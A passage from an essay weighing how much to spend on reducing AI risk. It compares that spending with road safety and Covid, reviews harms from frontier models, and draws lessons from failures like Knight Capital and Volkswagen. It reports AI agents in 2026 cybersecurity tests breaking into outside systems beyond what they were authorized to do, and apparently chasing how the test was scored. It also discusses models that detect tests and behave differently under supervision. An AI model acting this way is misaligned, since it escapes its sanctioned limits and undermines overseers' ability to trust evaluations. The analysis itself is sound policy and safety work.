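If the risk is 1%, the money would be well spent even if it removed only a fairly small share of that risk, but if the risk is 0.01%, removing all of it would not justify the spending. Counting nine future lives for each present one would divide the share that must be removed by ten. The spending would then be worthwhile at a risk of 0.01% if it removed at least 86% of the risk.

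Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices about very small risks, so it may not apply to large ones. Few people could pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death. Jones's full model accounts for this by treating each additional dollar given up as a greater loss than the last. It can't make a similar correction for the effectiveness of the spending, because nobody knows what $300 billion a year of safety research would achieve, or whether enough qualified people exist to do it.

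Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows a country can accept large costs to save lives. But doctors could count Covid deaths every day, and much of the lost output came from people staying home for their own safety rather than from a government programme.

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. This is a fair objection to any exact figure, but governments must still decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and a government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were small or the remedies useless.

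The money could also be spent on making roads safer. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, a risk of about 0.12% per person over a decade. By Jones's method, ending those deaths would be worth about $12,000 per person, as much as cutting a 1% risk from AI by an eighth. Waymo's record suggests that automated driving could prevent many road injuries, and people can check its progress by counting crashes.

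### What frontier models have cost so far

The known costs of frontier models are small compared with the sums in these calculations. In one of the largest payments, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. That payment was a transfer, and it concerned how the company obtained its data rather than what its models did.

Criminals have also used frontier models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company denies responsibility. Frontier models also found some of the flaws that banks were hurrying to patch before the outages of November 2026.

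The break-ins of 2026 were different because the models themselves went beyond what people had authorized. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of agents had taken part and that their main goal seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered real outside systems during tests.

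There is no public estimate of the total cost of these events. They happened in tests of hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary office work, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many such tests the companies ran. But they are good evidence that capable models can break out of the limits of a test and do things nobody asked for, which a sceptic could still have called hypothetical before 2026.

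### Lessons from older systems

Some causes of the break-ins resembled those of earlier failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Knight Capital's failure also began with an installation that nobody checked. The OpenAI agents' interest in their scores resembles the pursuit of a proxy objective, since the scores were only supposed to indicate skill.

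Knight's trading limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Kasneci and Kasneci want software outside the model to decide whether to allow each action an AI agent proposes. It would allow low-risk actions automatically and require independent checks for dangerous ones. This is essentially the market access rule applied to agents, and it should work as long as the model cannot alter that software.

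Human supervision will probably fall short again, as it did when Michigan's investigators repeated the program's averaging error and when Uber's operator was watching television. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how people can come to trust a system more with each good result, even though those results are little evidence about rare, severe failures. A person who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day is likely to stop reading them.

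Thousands of companies may depend on one frontier model, just as many companies depended on CrowdStrike's software. Releasing updates in stages and keeping a fallback would help in both cases.

Testing methods are harder to transfer to frontier models. A 737 MAX behaved the same way whether or not an inspector was on board. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. A frontier model may detect a test without anyone having designed it to, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn that good behaviour under one kind of supervision may not continue under another. If a model can detect tests, passing a hundred of them is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use than the same number of successful test flights would be for an aircraft.

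Older systems could also take only a narrow range of actions. Knight's router could buy and sell shares, and the worst outcome for Knight was bankruptcy. A general-purpose agent with internet access can write software, send messages and use other people's computers, so its developer cannot list all the ways it might fail.

Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by studying accidents. Even Waymo's 271 million miles were too few for a reliable comparison of deaths. With 95% confidence, three years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only an annual risk above 63%. Newer models are also more capable than the ones that produced that record.

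Repairs may also be harder. Waymo corrected a fault in its whole fleet within 12 days because it controlled every car, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.
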